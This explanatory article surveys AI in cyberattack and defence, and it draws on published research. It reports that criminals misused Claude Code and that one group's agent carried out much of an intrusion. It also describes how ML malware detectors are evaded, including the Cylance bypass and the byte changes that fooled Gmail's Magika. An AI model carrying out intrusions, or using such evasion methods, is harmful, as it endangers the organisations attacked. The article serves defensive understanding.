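# AI in Cyberattack and Cyberdefence: How It Is Used and Which Risks Have Been Observed

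## How intrusions and defences work, and where AI entered

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data from people who have no right to use them. Both defenders and attackers now use artificial intelligence. For more than two decades, defenders have used machine learning, in which programs learn rules from examples, to separate harmful email and software from harmless. Attackers use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write deceptive messages and malicious code, and a few have had them carry out whole stages of an attack. How much difference this makes is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing roughly how an ordinary break-in works.

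Most break-ins follow a similar pattern. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides them into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and "affect", in which attackers do what they came to do. Professionals often use the more detailed *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods, which has 14 headings running from reconnaissance to impact. The four stages are enough for the story below, which is about an invented company.

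### One intrusion from start to finish

Harrow Valves makes industrial valves and employs 200 people. The criminals who will rob it start with public information: a job advertisement that names the brand of its remote-access gateway (the machine through which staff log in from home) and a professional networking site that lists its IT staff. They then run a scan, an automated sweep of machines on the internet, to find out which version of the software the gateway runs. Harrow can see almost none of this, because every machine on the internet is scanned all day long and the company can't tell who has read its job advertisement. It can only reveal less, and the NCSC advises organisations to remove software details and staff roles from public documents and to set up machines so that they disclose little about themselves.

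The version number matters because that version has a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability, and one for this gateway is already circulating. The maker has released a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability, but Harrow's two administrators have put off installing it because doing so means an evening without remote access. The exposure window is the time during which an exploit exists and a system is still unpatched. Long exposure windows are normal. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), a summary of the American telecoms company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, gives a median of 43 days for organisations to fully fix vulnerabilities that the US government lists as under active attack, up from 32 days a year earlier. Organisations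 fully fixed only 26% of them.

Prompt patching would not have protected Harrow from a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers use before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix. Zero-days are no longer rare. *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, puts the mean time from patch to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the fix came out (Kutscher, 2026). Prompt patching still helps, because once a zero-day becomes public, people build reusable tools that let far less skilled attackers exploit it.

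The criminals could instead have bought an employee's password or obtained one through social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access, data or money. Phishing does this with deceptive messages or, in its spoken form, telephone calls. A caller might, for example, tell the help desk that they are a colleague who has lost a phone and needs a new login. Harrow might notice a login from an unfamiliar country. It could also require a second proof of identity, which defeats a bought password but not always a persuasive caller. In a real case that the NCSC describes, attackers worked out what interested a system administrator at a prominent British organisation and sent a tailored email to the administrator's private address. The administrator downloaded a malicious document from a file-sharing service. Once opened, it repeatedly displayed requests for permission to run a program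 until the administrator clicked "OK". Screenshots then left the organisation for nearly a week before its monitoring detected the traffic.

At Harrow the exploit works, and the intruders install a small program that gives them remote control. A detector, which is a program that labels files, messages or activity as harmful or harmless, could catch the intrusion at this point. Harrow has a detector on every laptop but none on the gateway, because devices of that kind typically cannot run one. That is a good part of the reason intruders target them.

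Some groups specialise in breaking into systems and pass the access on to others, who carry out the rest of the attack. Kutscher reports that Mandiant's investigators found the median time between first entry and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. Defenders used to have hours to investigate a minor-looking alert, but it may now be their only warning before the more serious stage of the attack begins.

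One gateway holds little worth stealing, so the intruders collect stored passwords, map the network and log in to other machines until they control an administrator's account. This is called lateral movement. The American cybersecurity agency CISA says that intruders who use real logins and the system's own tools may be harder to notice than those who bring their own software, because there is no malicious file for a detector to flag. Defenders can still look for unusual behaviour, such as an accounts clerk's login connecting to the engineering server at two in the morning. To catch this, Harrow needs records of logins, a fair idea of what normal activity looks like, and someone to check the records. It can also limit each account's rights so that the clerk's login gives no access to anything an intruder would want. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days,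 and for a median of 122 days in the espionage cases. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases.

The intruders then copy the design drawings and the payroll out of the network, delete the backups, and run ransomware, software that encrypts files so that their owner cannot open them. They demand money for the key and more for not publishing the drawings. Harrow's last chance to spot and stop the attack was the large data transfer to an unknown address. After that, its ability to restore its files without the key depends on whether it kept a copy that an administrator's account could not reach. Verizon found ransomware in 48% of the breaches it studied. Of the victims, 69% did not pay, and the median payment among those who did was $139,875.

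### Where AI entered

Nothing at Harrow required AI. Defenders were the first to use it, around the turn of the century, in statistical filters that learned from labelled examples which words tend to indicate spam and which file features tend to indicate malware (malicious software).

The second step came with language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. From late 2022, they were good and cheap enough for anyone to use in writing and coding. A criminal could use one to script the call to Harrow's help desk or repair a faulty exploit, and Harrow's administrators could use one to explain an unfamiliar alert.

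The third step is the agent, a language model connected to tools, which plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. It runs each command itself, reads the result and goes on to the next, whereas an adviser only suggests commands for a person to run.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorted the activity of 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 69% had used Anthropic's model, Claude, to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware, while only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement. Although 80% worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's agentic coding tool, they used it chiefly to prepare attacks. The exceptions, which included an espionage group whose agent carried out much of an intrusion itself, scored highest on Anthropic's risk scale.

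### Four levels of evidence

Suppose someone claims that AI can do to a real company what the criminals did to Harrow. The claim might be a forecast of what models or attackers will do. It might rest on a test in which an agent got through a cyber range, a simulated computer network where people can safely practise attack and defence. It might rest on a real attack in which an investigator found traces of a model being used. Or it might rest on a count of AI use across many intrusions, with a fixed rule for what qualifies.

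These levels provide different information. A test shows what a model can do under the tester's conditions, often without alert defenders, but not whether criminals actually do it. A real case proves that something happens, but not how often. A count gives the frequency but is published late. Verizon's 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, before the stronger models of 2026 existed. Counts are therefore the better guide to last year's losses, but tests may be better for predicting next year's.

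Claims about AI use can mislead when they move from one level to another, such as from a group to its individual attacks. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Of the 2,811 attacks it listed, 2,272 were by groups classed as users of AI, and it counted every attack by those groups as AI-driven, whether or not AI had any part in it. The classification was also poorly supported. For the group Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper's table cites a web page headed "Poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a forecast about the year after the period covered.

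The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of these groups, objected that the paper's claim about their use of AI was untrue and that it gave no evidence for it. MIT Sloan took the paper down, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it". The second point is fair, but it seems inconsistent with giving a figure to two decimal places.

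Accurate figures can also be misreported. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, regardless of whether people or AI had found the flaw and written the exploit. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), attached the words "in an AI world" to that figure. The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* then claimed that AI had helped hackers in 31% of recent breaches. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, made the same error in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers attributed the rise in vulnerability exploitation more to slow patching than to AI.

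### Who produces the evidence

Only an AI company can read what its users asked its models to do, sometimes before any victim knows of an attack. It cannot see how people use rival models or models run on their own machines, and it often cannot tell whether an attack worked. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because enough detail was available about them, which probably favours busier users. They report that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year, but concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. A study like this also benefits the company by showing that its models are powerful and that it catches people who misuse them.

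The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint body, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, is in a similar position. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to the US Congress on the Forum's behalf, Meserole (2026) called letting defenders use advanced AI first one of the most effective responses to AI-enabled attacks. That may well be right, but the Forum's members also sell advanced AI.

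Security vendors and incident responders work inside victims' networks, so they can establish what intruders did after entry. Mandiant's review draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigation. But a vendor's evidence comes from its own clients, and it publishes partly to win more of them. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021) examined 629 public reports by such firms from 2009 to 2018 and found that 82 discussed a threat to civil society, such as spying on activists and journalists, who can rarely pay for protection. They attribute this small share to marketing, which rewards reports of dramatic attacks on wealthy targets. They add that independent research centres are biased in the opposite direction. A vendor's sober statement therefore deserves extra weight. Mandiant's owner, Google, sells AI for defence, yet Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider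 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

Verizon tries to avoid the single-vendor problem by pooling cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurance brokers. The choice of cases affects the results considerably. Exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way in for the sixth year running in Mandiant's cases, but for the first time in 19 editions in Verizon's. A fall in stolen passwords put them first in Verizon's data, and Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) notes that part of that fall came from a change in Verizon's method. Pooling also leaves a more serious gap. An appendix to the full report, Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), explains that a breach enters the data only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it and a contributor had the case, so attacks stopped by an AI detector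 would not appear.

National agencies can draw on secret intelligence and victims' reports, but they often publish their conclusions without the evidence. They write to get organisations to act. *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, a notice from Northern Ireland's public agency, the NI Cyber Security Centre, lists five urgent steps for businesses and contains no figures. In another appendix to Verizon's full report, three US Secret Service officials write that agentic AI "invents" new tricks. Verizon's own data suggest otherwise, at least for 2025, when fewer than 2.5% of the observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques with at most one earlier example. Governments also run surveys, which reach ordinary firms that no vendor serves. The UK government acknowledges that the organisations it surveys can report only the attacks they detected.

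Academics publish their methods, which lets others find mistakes, and they can run controlled tests. They seldom have direct access to live attacks, so they rely on vendors' data or partner with vendors. Two of the four people who wrote the withdrawn MIT paper worked for the security company Safe Security. Researchers also have a career incentive to report startling percentages, which get more attention than careful ones.

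Verizon's 2026 findings on how attackers use AI draw on 11 months of the same Anthropic records that Guru and colleagues analysed over 12 months, so agreement between the two may not be independent confirmation. According to *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst*, a blog summary by jcmunera, Verizon stressed how familiar the techniques were, and fewer than 1% of the 793 actors in its share of the data were rated high or critical risk. Anthropic stressed the rise in the share of actors rated medium risk or above, from 33% to 56%. Both descriptions can be accurate, because nearly all the actors rated above low risk were rated medium.

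## How machine learning detects attacks

Machine learning might have caught Harrow's intruders through the detector on each laptop or a program monitoring for unusual logins, such as the accounts clerk's. The laptop detector would be a classifier, which learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless items. The login monitor would be an anomaly detector, which learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it.

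### A classifier for files

A classifier needs more labelled files than people can inspect by hand. For *EMBER2024*, a public dataset of about 3.2 million files, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) took the labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with about 70 antivirus products. They made sure that any file they presumed harmless was rescanned at least 30 days after it first appeared, which gave antivirus makers time to add detection for new malware. They labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it and malicious if at least five unrelated products did, and they discarded the rest.

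A program then turns each file, without running it, into a list of 2,568 numbers called features. The features include the file's size, how random its bytes look (encrypted or compressed code looks random), whether it contains text resembling web addresses, and details of its digital signature.

The learning method uses decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a file's features that ends in a score. Training begins with one tree, and each new tree is trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. After 500 rounds, the trees together give a new file a higher score the more it resembles the malware in the training data.

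Someone still has to choose the threshold, the score above which a file triggers an alert. The usual method is to run the classifier on labelled files that it has not trained on and set the threshold so that only a tolerable share of the harmless files score above it. That share is the false positive rate. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a similar classifier, whose scores run from 0 to 1, to a false positive rate of 0.1%. The resulting threshold was 0.983, so a file scoring 0.9 would pass as harmless. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless files.

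Joyce and colleagues trained their classifier on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 94.48% of the malware.

### An anomaly detector for activity

An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks, and it can be very simple. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) presents one that counts the packets (small units of data) crossing a network in each ten-second window. It first learns two values, Q1 and Q3, from a period without attacks. A quarter of the windows in that period have counts below Q1, and a quarter have counts above Q3. The detector then raises an alert whenever a later count is below Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) or above Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1). If Q1 were 400 packets and Q3 were 600, it would flag any window with fewer than 100 or more than 900.

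Kitsune, a more elaborate detector used for comparison, computes 115 features for each packet and passes them to 12 autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. Kitsune's are trained only on normal traffic, so they rebuild normal packets well and unfamiliar ones badly, and the size of the error shows how unusual the packet is. A final autoencoder combines the 12 results into one anomaly score. The operator sets the threshold based on the scores of normal traffic.

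A login monitor can work in the same way, with features such as the hour, the account and the machine it connects to. But it only flags logins as unusual, and many unusual logins are innocent. Harrow's clerk, for example, might be finishing the year-end accounts. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised this objection in an influential 2010 paper on network intrusion detection, using the term "semantic gap" for the difference between finding an anomaly and usefully reporting an attack. They also pointed out that real network traffic varies enormously, so a threshold that works in one test may not suit another network, or the same network a month later. If an intruder is already inside during the learning period, the detector may also learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal.

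### Why most alerts can be false

Whoever receives the alerts mainly wants to know what share of them are real attacks. This share is the detector's precision. It depends on the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of malicious events that the detector flags, on the false positive rate (FPR), and on π, the share of all events that are malicious:

precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

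Precision is the share of a detector's alerts that are true. Suppose a company logs a million events a day, 10 of them malicious, and its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so its precision is about 1%. Accuracy, the share of all events labelled correctly, is misleading here because a program that labelled every event harmless would be 99.999% accurate without detecting any attacks.

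Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about an imaginary site with a few dozen users. The site produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records, so π is 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector missed nothing, it would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The detection rate matters far less, since cutting it from 100% to 70% at the lower false positive rate reduces precision only from about 66% to 58%. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

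The figures for that site were assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare event. If the 10 malicious events in the earlier example all belong to one intrusion, the detector needs to catch only one of them. Its owner could raise the threshold until it caught half of the malicious events and flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless ones. That would produce about 5 true alerts and 10 false ones a day. If each malicious event were caught or missed independently, the chance of missing all ten would be about 1 in 1,000. In practice, one intruder's traces tend to resemble each other, so the real chance is higher. Even so, this detector may be much more useful than one that misses only 1% of malicious events but raises far more false alerts.

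### Why laboratory scores run high

A classifier's precision in a test carries over to real use only if the share of malicious items is the same in both. Half of the files in the EMBER2024 test set are malicious, and the classifier's precision there is about 99% at a 1% false positive rate. If only one file in 1,000 were malicious, its precision at the same false positive rate would be about 9%. Joyce and colleagues note that many uses require false positive rates below 0.1%.

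Tests can mislead for reasons other than their share of malicious items. Arp and colleagues listed ten common errors and checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for them, with two reviewers per paper. Every paper had at least three of the errors. In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem, and in 73%, training used information that would not be available in practice. All 49 researchers who answered a survey about the findings agreed that their own paper might contain at least one of the errors.

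Arp and colleagues also measured how much such errors affect results. Researchers often take harmless Android apps from Google's store and malicious ones from other sources, often Chinese app stores. When Arp and colleagues trained a well-known classifier, Drebin, on such a mixture, it caught 96.4% of the malware. When they used malware from Google's store instead, it caught 84.6%. One of the five features that pointed most strongly to a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise where an app came from. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden most of the problem.

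On a recording of malware called Mirai spreading through a small network of three PCs and nine other devices, the packet counter caught 99.6% of the malicious packets at a 0.1% false positive rate, while Kitsune caught 88.2%. Arp and colleagues argue that the simulated attack was so obvious that a trivial method could find it, and that a test this easy can't justify a complicated neural network. They do not recommend counting packets as a defence.

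Discarding files with uncertain labels also makes a test easier. The EMBER2024 test set leaves out files that only a few antivirus products flagged, although a second opinion would be most useful on those files. Arp and colleagues advise against removing items with uncertain labels from test data for this reason, but keeping them means someone has to determine whether they are malicious.

Research on language models also has these problems. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a similar review of security research involving language models, found at least one error in every paper it examined. The papers themselves discussed fewer than 16% of the errors that the reviewers thought likely or certain.

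### Malware changes over time

Criminals keep rewriting their malware, sometimes to get past detectors and sometimes just to improve it, and new malware families appear. As a result, the files a classifier has to label become less and less like the ones it was trained on, a problem researchers call concept drift.

Tests often hide how much detection worsens as malware changes, because they shuffle files from all years together before dividing them into training and test sets. The classifier then trains on relatives of the malware it will meet in the test, including some that appeared later. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that such shuffling and unrealistic proportions of malware had inflated published results, some with F1 scores of 0.99. (F1 combines precision and the true positive rate, and 1 is perfect.) They tested three classifiers on 129,000 Android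 apps spanning more than three years.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the work, under the same title, to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. With apps from all years mixed together and 90% malware in both the training and test sets, Drebin scored 0.98. When they cut the malware to 10%, close to published estimates for Android, its score fell to 0.85. When they also trained it only on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the following four years, its score fell to 0.47. A neural network using the same features did worse, at 0.36.

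That test is severe, because no competent vendor would go four years without updating a detector, but it shows how much of a good score can come from the test's design. Kan and colleagues propose three rules. All training data should be older than all test data, and the test set should contain a realistic share of malware. The harmless and malicious items should come from the same period, since otherwise a classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by checking for system functions that did not exist when the malware was written.

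EMBER2024 follows the rule about time, and its results suggest that a gap of a few weeks does little harm on its own. Joyce and colleagues measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds and is 1 for a perfect detector. The classifier detected new versions of familiar malware well during the 12 test weeks, scoring 0.9971 on the ordinary test set. It scored 0.8992 on 75 families that were absent from its training data, and 0.5722 on 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had missed at first.

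Part of that fall is again due to the base-rate effect. Malware made up half of the ordinary test set, but less than 1% of the test with new families and about 2% of the test with missed files. Scores were still lower on the missed files than on the new families, even though the missed files were less rare, so they really are harder to detect.

Drift also occurs on Windows, over a longer period. Saul and colleagues trained a conventional file classifier on data from September 2019, and its F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the following year. For nine months it missed fewer than 5% of files from families it had trained on, but by September 2020 it was missing 15% of them. Retraining every month, with expert labels for 1% of the previous month's files, prevented most of the decline. Drift is perhaps best seen as a maintenance problem, but a buyer can't judge its size from a score measured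 on the day of release.

### Language models as detectors

A language model can judge whether a file is malicious without special training on labelled malware. Saul and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro reports on what 1,000 programs did when run in a sandbox, an isolated machine for watching suspicious software. The model identified 96.2% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs, which the researchers considered too many for practical use. It flagged one harmless program partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. Such changes are uncommon, but 2.3% of the harmless programs in the researchers' collection did something that matched that description.

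Trident detects malware by taking a majority vote among a conventional file classifier, Gemini's own verdict and a set of detection rules that Gemini wrote. Gemini produced 13,998 rules from 4,307 malware reports, and the researchers discarded every rule that matched any of 7,006 harmless programs or failed for other reasons, which left 8,648. Trident caught 96.4% of malware with a false positive rate of 0.03%, and its F1 score was the same at the end of the year as at the beginning.

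Saul and colleagues suggest that general knowledge helps a language model avoid false clues. In one earlier dataset, the word "Spotify" appeared only in reports on malware. A conventional classifier would treat the word as a sign of malware, but a language model's training data includes many other mentions of the music service.

Gemini's training data may also have included some of the test files, since the main data date from 2019 and 2020. To check this, Saul and colleagues repeated the rule-writing with malware from 2026, which was newer than anything in the training data. The rules detected 93.9% of this malware, compared with 94.2% in the original test. The researchers could not obtain new harmless programs, so they could not check whether the very low false positive rate holds for recent software.

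*TRIAGE-CPG* (Sava, Küchler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models could judge 600 Windows programs from their code, without running them. Each model read about 40 of a program's functions, out of an average of around 1,000, and labelled the program harmless, malicious or suspicious (needing closer examination). The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 65% of the malware, marked another 12% as suspicious and cleared nearly a quarter. It also cleared 94% of the harmless programs. Gemma 4 26B, a smaller Google model, flagged 88% of the malware but also most of the harmless programs. The owner of a conventional classifier can adjust the balance between missed attacks and false alarms by moving its threshold, but here, with identical instructions, that balance depended largely on the choice of model.

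The table gives each detector's precision, calculated from these results and counting only firm verdicts of "malicious". The detectors were tested on different files, so the scores do not rank them fairly.

| Detector | Malware flagged | Harmless files flagged | Precision if half of files are malicious | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File classifier (Joyce and colleagues) | 94.48% | 1% | 99% | 9% |
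| Gemini 3 Pro alone (Saul and colleagues) | 96.2% | 8.8% | 92% | 1% |
| Trident (Saul and colleagues) | 96.4% | 0.03% | over 99.9% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Sava and colleagues) | 65% | 4% | 94% | 2% |

All four detectors appear to perform well on a test set that is half malware, but only Trident would raise mostly true alerts on a more realistic stream of files.

Other tests found the same tendency towards false alarms. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026), the best set-up reached an average F1 score of 0.91 but tended to err by flagging harmless packages. In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (2026), a conventional classifier trained on 1,200 files reached 98.5% accuracy on malware from 2017. Most of the language models tested, which dated from 2024 and early 2025, caught plenty of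 malware but with much lower precision.

Detecting attacks in system logs is harder because a few malicious events lie among tens of thousands of ordinary ones. *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on recordings of staged attacks. On the easier group of recordings, average precision was 0.893 and the false positive rate was 0.008%. On a noisier group, precision fell to 0.614 and the false positive rate rose to 0.128%. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) also found that five models often mistook harmless activity for attacks, apparently because of odd file names and bursts of activity.

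Newer models may well do better than these. However, Sun and colleagues made the task easier for their models by trimming each log to the attack and equal periods before and after it. A company monitoring its own logs does not know where to trim them, and on most days they may contain no attack.

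## How attackers evade learned detectors

Most of the detection rates above come from tests on malware that nobody had altered to fool the classifier. Attackers can target a learned detector in two ways, evasion and poisoning. Evasion means changing a harmful item so that the detector labels it harmless, though it still does harm. This requires no access to the training data. Poisoning means corrupting the training data, for instance by adding malware labelled as harmless, so that the detector makes mistakes that help the attacker.

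### The attacker's problem

Suppose the intruders at Harrow Valves want their ransomware to get past the detector on the company's laptops. Call the ransomware file z, its list of features φ(z), the detector's score for that list s(φ(z)), and the alert threshold τ. The intruders need a series of changes, T, such that

s(φ(T(z))) < τ, and T(z) still does what z did.

The first condition is easier to meet than it may look. Defenders set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so the ransomware only has to lower the detector's malware score slightly, not resemble harmless software.

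Researchers often search for T with gradients. A gradient shows how much, and in which direction, a small change to each of the model's input numbers would move the score. Someone who has the model, or a similar one to practise on, can use the gradient to keep adjusting the input until the score falls below the threshold.

Gradient-based attacks work well on images because an attacker can set each pixel to any value independently of the others. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains why programs are harder. A gradient may point to feature values that would fool the detector, but there is usually no way to work back from those values to a program that has them. Changes to a program also have side effects. Adding one function may require adding others that it depends on, and these alter features that the attacker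 wanted to leave alone. If x is the program's original feature values, δ the intended change and η the side effects, the detector scores x + δ + η, and the attacker generally can't calculate η in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on any realistic attack:

- The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically. Adding code is usually safe, while removing it may break the program.
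- The program must still do its job. No general method can prove that two programs behave identically, so the attacker has to test the altered version.
- The result should look plausible to a human analyst.
- The changes must survive any cleaning that happens before the detector sees the file, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Researchers have proved that an attack on the program can exist only if some permitted change to the feature values would fool the classifier. If the attacker can also change any feature by any amount, an attack is certain to exist. People attacking image classifiers can nearly do this, but malware writers usually have to search by trial and error for an attack that works.

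The search still took only a few minutes per app on average when the team automatically added code from harmless apps to malicious ones, using a collection of 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. The altered apps evaded both Drebin, the Android classifier in the tests above, and a hardened version that bases its decisions on more features. The experiment assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, which makes evasion easier than it would be with less knowledge.

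Malware is in one respect easier to disguise than a picture. An altered photograph has to look the same to a person, which limits how much an attacker can change. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that malware has no such limit, because a file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as dangerous if it still runs. How much an altered file's appearance matters therefore depends on whether a person ever looks at it.

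### Tests against commercial products

In July 2019, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber published a method for bypassing Cylance PROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built around a neural network. Without rewriting the malware, the researchers added text to malicious files to shift the product's score towards harmless. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports the researchers' finding that the method worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. Even at 50%, an unskilled attacker would soon have found a file that worked.

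Cylance issued a patch within three days. It added checks for tampering, trained the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, expected the patch to stop the published text from working and make similar tricks harder to find. It also thought attackers could almost certainly still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features, because the weakness was common to machine learning.

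Six years later, Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, found a weakness in Gmail. Gmail first checks attachments against known malware, then identifies each file's type and sends it to a specialised scanner. For some files, the second step relied on a neural network called Magika. The researchers altered files so that Magika sent them to the wrong scanner, and changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases across seven common file formats. With Gmail's permission, they then got a malicious PDF through to an account of their own. To do this, they had to make some further changes to avoid older checks and use a PDF that popular antivirus products did not already recognise.

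Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same version, so the team could compute gradients on the model it was attacking. Few attackers have such access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which surveyed 271 practitioners, found that research often assumes more access than attackers usually have.

### What the main defences can do

Defenders can retrain the detector on evasive samples with the correct labels. Nasr and colleagues tried this on Magika. Training against changes of up to 10 bytes reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of up to 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. The retrained model resisted small changes, but nearly every attack worked once the attacker altered more bytes than the training had covered. At Gmail's scale, a loss of even two percentage points would mean a great many more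 misclassified files.

They also tried keeping the working model different from the published one. When the only difference was the random starting values used in training, attacks that changed 10 bytes worked 35% of the time, down from 90%. An attacker could reverse most of that drop by training several substitute models and finding changes that fooled all of them. Other variations, such as having the model read different parts of the file, failed in much the same way against an attacker with enough computing power.

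The version that Google adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. An attacker with 512 substitute models had to change 50 bytes to succeed against this version 20% of the time. Someone who obtained the key, or who could make a very large number of attempts against the live system, might still get through. The researchers said they aimed only to stop Magika from being the weakest part of Gmail's defences.

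Combining several detectors can help more than improving one. If three detectors each independently missed 10% of altered files, only 1 altered file in 1,000 would get past all three. But similar detectors tend to share weaknesses, which is why attacks developed on one model often work on another. False alarms can also add up, since three detectors that each flag 0.1% of harmless files could together flag almost 0.3%. How the detectors are arranged matters too. In Gmail, one model decided which scanner would examine a file, so fooling that model weakened every check after it. The CERT Coordination Center recommended using different kinds of layers, such as a check on the email server or the network as well as on the computer.

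A third defence is to watch what a program does once it starts. This is harder to evade, because an attacker can change a file's appearance fairly freely but can't stop ransomware from encrypting files without defeating its purpose. However, malware can check whether it is in a sandbox and stop if it finds signs of one. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a sample that ran a series of such checks, and adds that sandboxes have led to hundreds of evasion techniques. Watching programs on the real computer avoids the sandbox checks, but the malware may do damage before the detector has seen enough to identify it.

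### What attackers have done in practice

Real attackers may not need gradients. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. The team also obtained data from a security company whose detector used deep learning to recognise phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the others, the team found tricks that had been known for decades but still confused the detector.

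This is good evidence that simple evasion occurs in real attacks, but it doesn't show how often, because the team examined only a small subset closely. It is weaker evidence that gradient attacks do not occur, because a page that completely fooled the detector would have been confidently classified as "harmless" and never reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

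Their explanation is that attackers choose whichever working method takes the least money and effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible, the winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winning team last, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of how much human time an attack takes. Of 88 papers on attacking machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

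Detectors in use are also harder to probe than a model in a laboratory. Facebook's spam detection, for example, had several layers that mixed machine learning with other methods. The early layers blocked spammers who made many attempts, and spammers did not see the final result immediately, so they could not easily tell which change had helped.

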